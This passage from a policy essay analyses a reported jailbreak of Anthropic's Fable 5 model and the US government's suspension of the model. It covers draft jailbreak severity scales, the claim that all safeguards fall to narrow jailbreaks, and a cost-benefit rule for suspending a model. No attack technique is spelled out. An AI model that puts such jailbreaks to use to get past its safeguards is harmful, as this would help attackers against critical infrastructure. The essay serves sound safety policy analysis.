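The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers cannot lower the level, but they may raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever its breadth or ease of use.

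By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0, because other models could do everything in the report. If its capability gain scored even 1, the other three axes would count too, and at least two might score high, because Moussouris's description suggests that the technique took little skill and press reports soon made its general nature public. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the jailbreak up by more than one level. Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about capability gain, so they could have used the scale to decide what to test, but it would not have settled the dispute.

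A scale that developers write and apply themselves could miss several things. The ban on lowering a level helps, but the developer may have assigned the scores it starts from. A developer that chose easy targets, or compared its model with a generous list of rivals, could reach zero without breaking a rule. Government testers or an outside laboratory would need access to the unguarded model to check the result.

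The scale can also underrate a jailbreak that skilled attackers have. If a state's hackers spent months finding a technique and kept it secret, its discoverability would be low, even though the people most able to cause damage already had it. Reviewers could raise the level, but only if they knew about the jailbreak.

More importantly for a robustness trigger, the scale rates individual jailbreaks, not the overall condition of the safeguards. Ten new CJS-1 jailbreaks in a month might mean that a model had become much easier to attack, but each would still be rated CJS-1 unless a reviewer decided that they were worse in combination. The scale doesn't record how many hours a jailbreak took to find, how long it remained open, or whether a variant worked after the repair. It also covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak for biological weapons would need a different scale. Anthropic promises to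 start deploying mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but this commitment does not restrict access to the model in the meantime.

The idea was still at the draft stage in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework from the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes similar to those in Anthropic's draft, and it also gives most weight to capability gain. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. A zero does not mean that a developer may ignore the jailbreak. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's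 draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

### The order as a trigger

Officials had not published a level of robustness that Fable 5 had to maintain. Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI earlier in June, but its testing program was voluntary. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the program explicitly avoided a licensing regime. After the suspension, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That bar measures capability, and the official did not say how robust a model above it would need to be.

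If the implied threshold was a single narrow jailbreak, every leading model would cross it, so it couldn't distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company has an interest in saying so, but AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which supports the point.

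The finding also did not show that robustness had fallen. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the company. The weakness Amazon found two days after launch had presumably been there from the start. Bank examiners can also lower a bank's category by correcting its figures, but they then recalculate the same ratio, and no one had a comparable number for Fable 5.

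Officials tried a milder step first. A senior White House official, quoted by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, described the controls as "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. But officials had asked for a fix or a withdrawal, within 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, and the order that followed removed the model from everyone. There were intermediate options, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though officials might have doubted that the classifiers would recognize them all.

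The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. It applied to foreign nationals, so an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. According to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation pointed out that the restriction even barred Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

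Officials had stated no measurable condition for lifting the controls. Press accounts suggested that they wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. Access returned more gradually than it had been suspended. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first, but only for organizations that the government had approved, so limits on who could use it replaced limits on what it would answer.

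Amazon, one of the companies that called officials, invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, and some of the other callers may have been competitors too. There is no evidence that any of them acted in bad faith. But if one company's report can get a rival's model taken off the market before anyone has independently tested the claim, companies have a reason to report weaknesses to the government first and to describe them in the most alarming terms. Developers would also have a reason to give outside researchers less access.

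### The case for acting fast

The government still had a reasonable argument for acting before it was sure. Attackers can use a cyber jailbreak within hours, and if Amazon's researchers could find one within two days of the launch, others could too. Officials had only Anthropic's assurance that the technique did not lead to anything dangerous, and Anthropic had a newly launched product to protect. A suspension is costly, but the government can lift it later, while the damage from an attack on a power grid or a bank may be irreversible.

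The decision can be written as a simple comparison:

suspend if p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the jailbreak opens up the model's full cyber capabilities, H is the expected harm per day if it does, and C is the cost per day of the suspension. If H were $1 billion and C were $30 million, both invented figures, a suspension would be worthwhile if p were above 3 percent. An official who thought Anthropic was 90 percent likely to be right would still suspend the model, because p would be 10 percent.

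The same comparison limits how long a suspension should last. If tests lower p to 1 percent, the losses from each further day exceed the harm it prevents. Anthropic says it confirmed on June 12 that other models could match what the report showed. If so, H would be close to zero, because it counts only harm that attackers could not cause with another model. The government had good reason to repeat Anthropic's check and to try the technique on harder targets, but it has not explained why these tests, or the repair, should take 18 days.

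C includes the disruption to the Glasswing partners as well as Anthropic's lost sales. The order also covered Mythos 5, so for two weeks the partners could not use that model to look for flaws in critical software. The more capable the model, the more that delay would have hindered their work.
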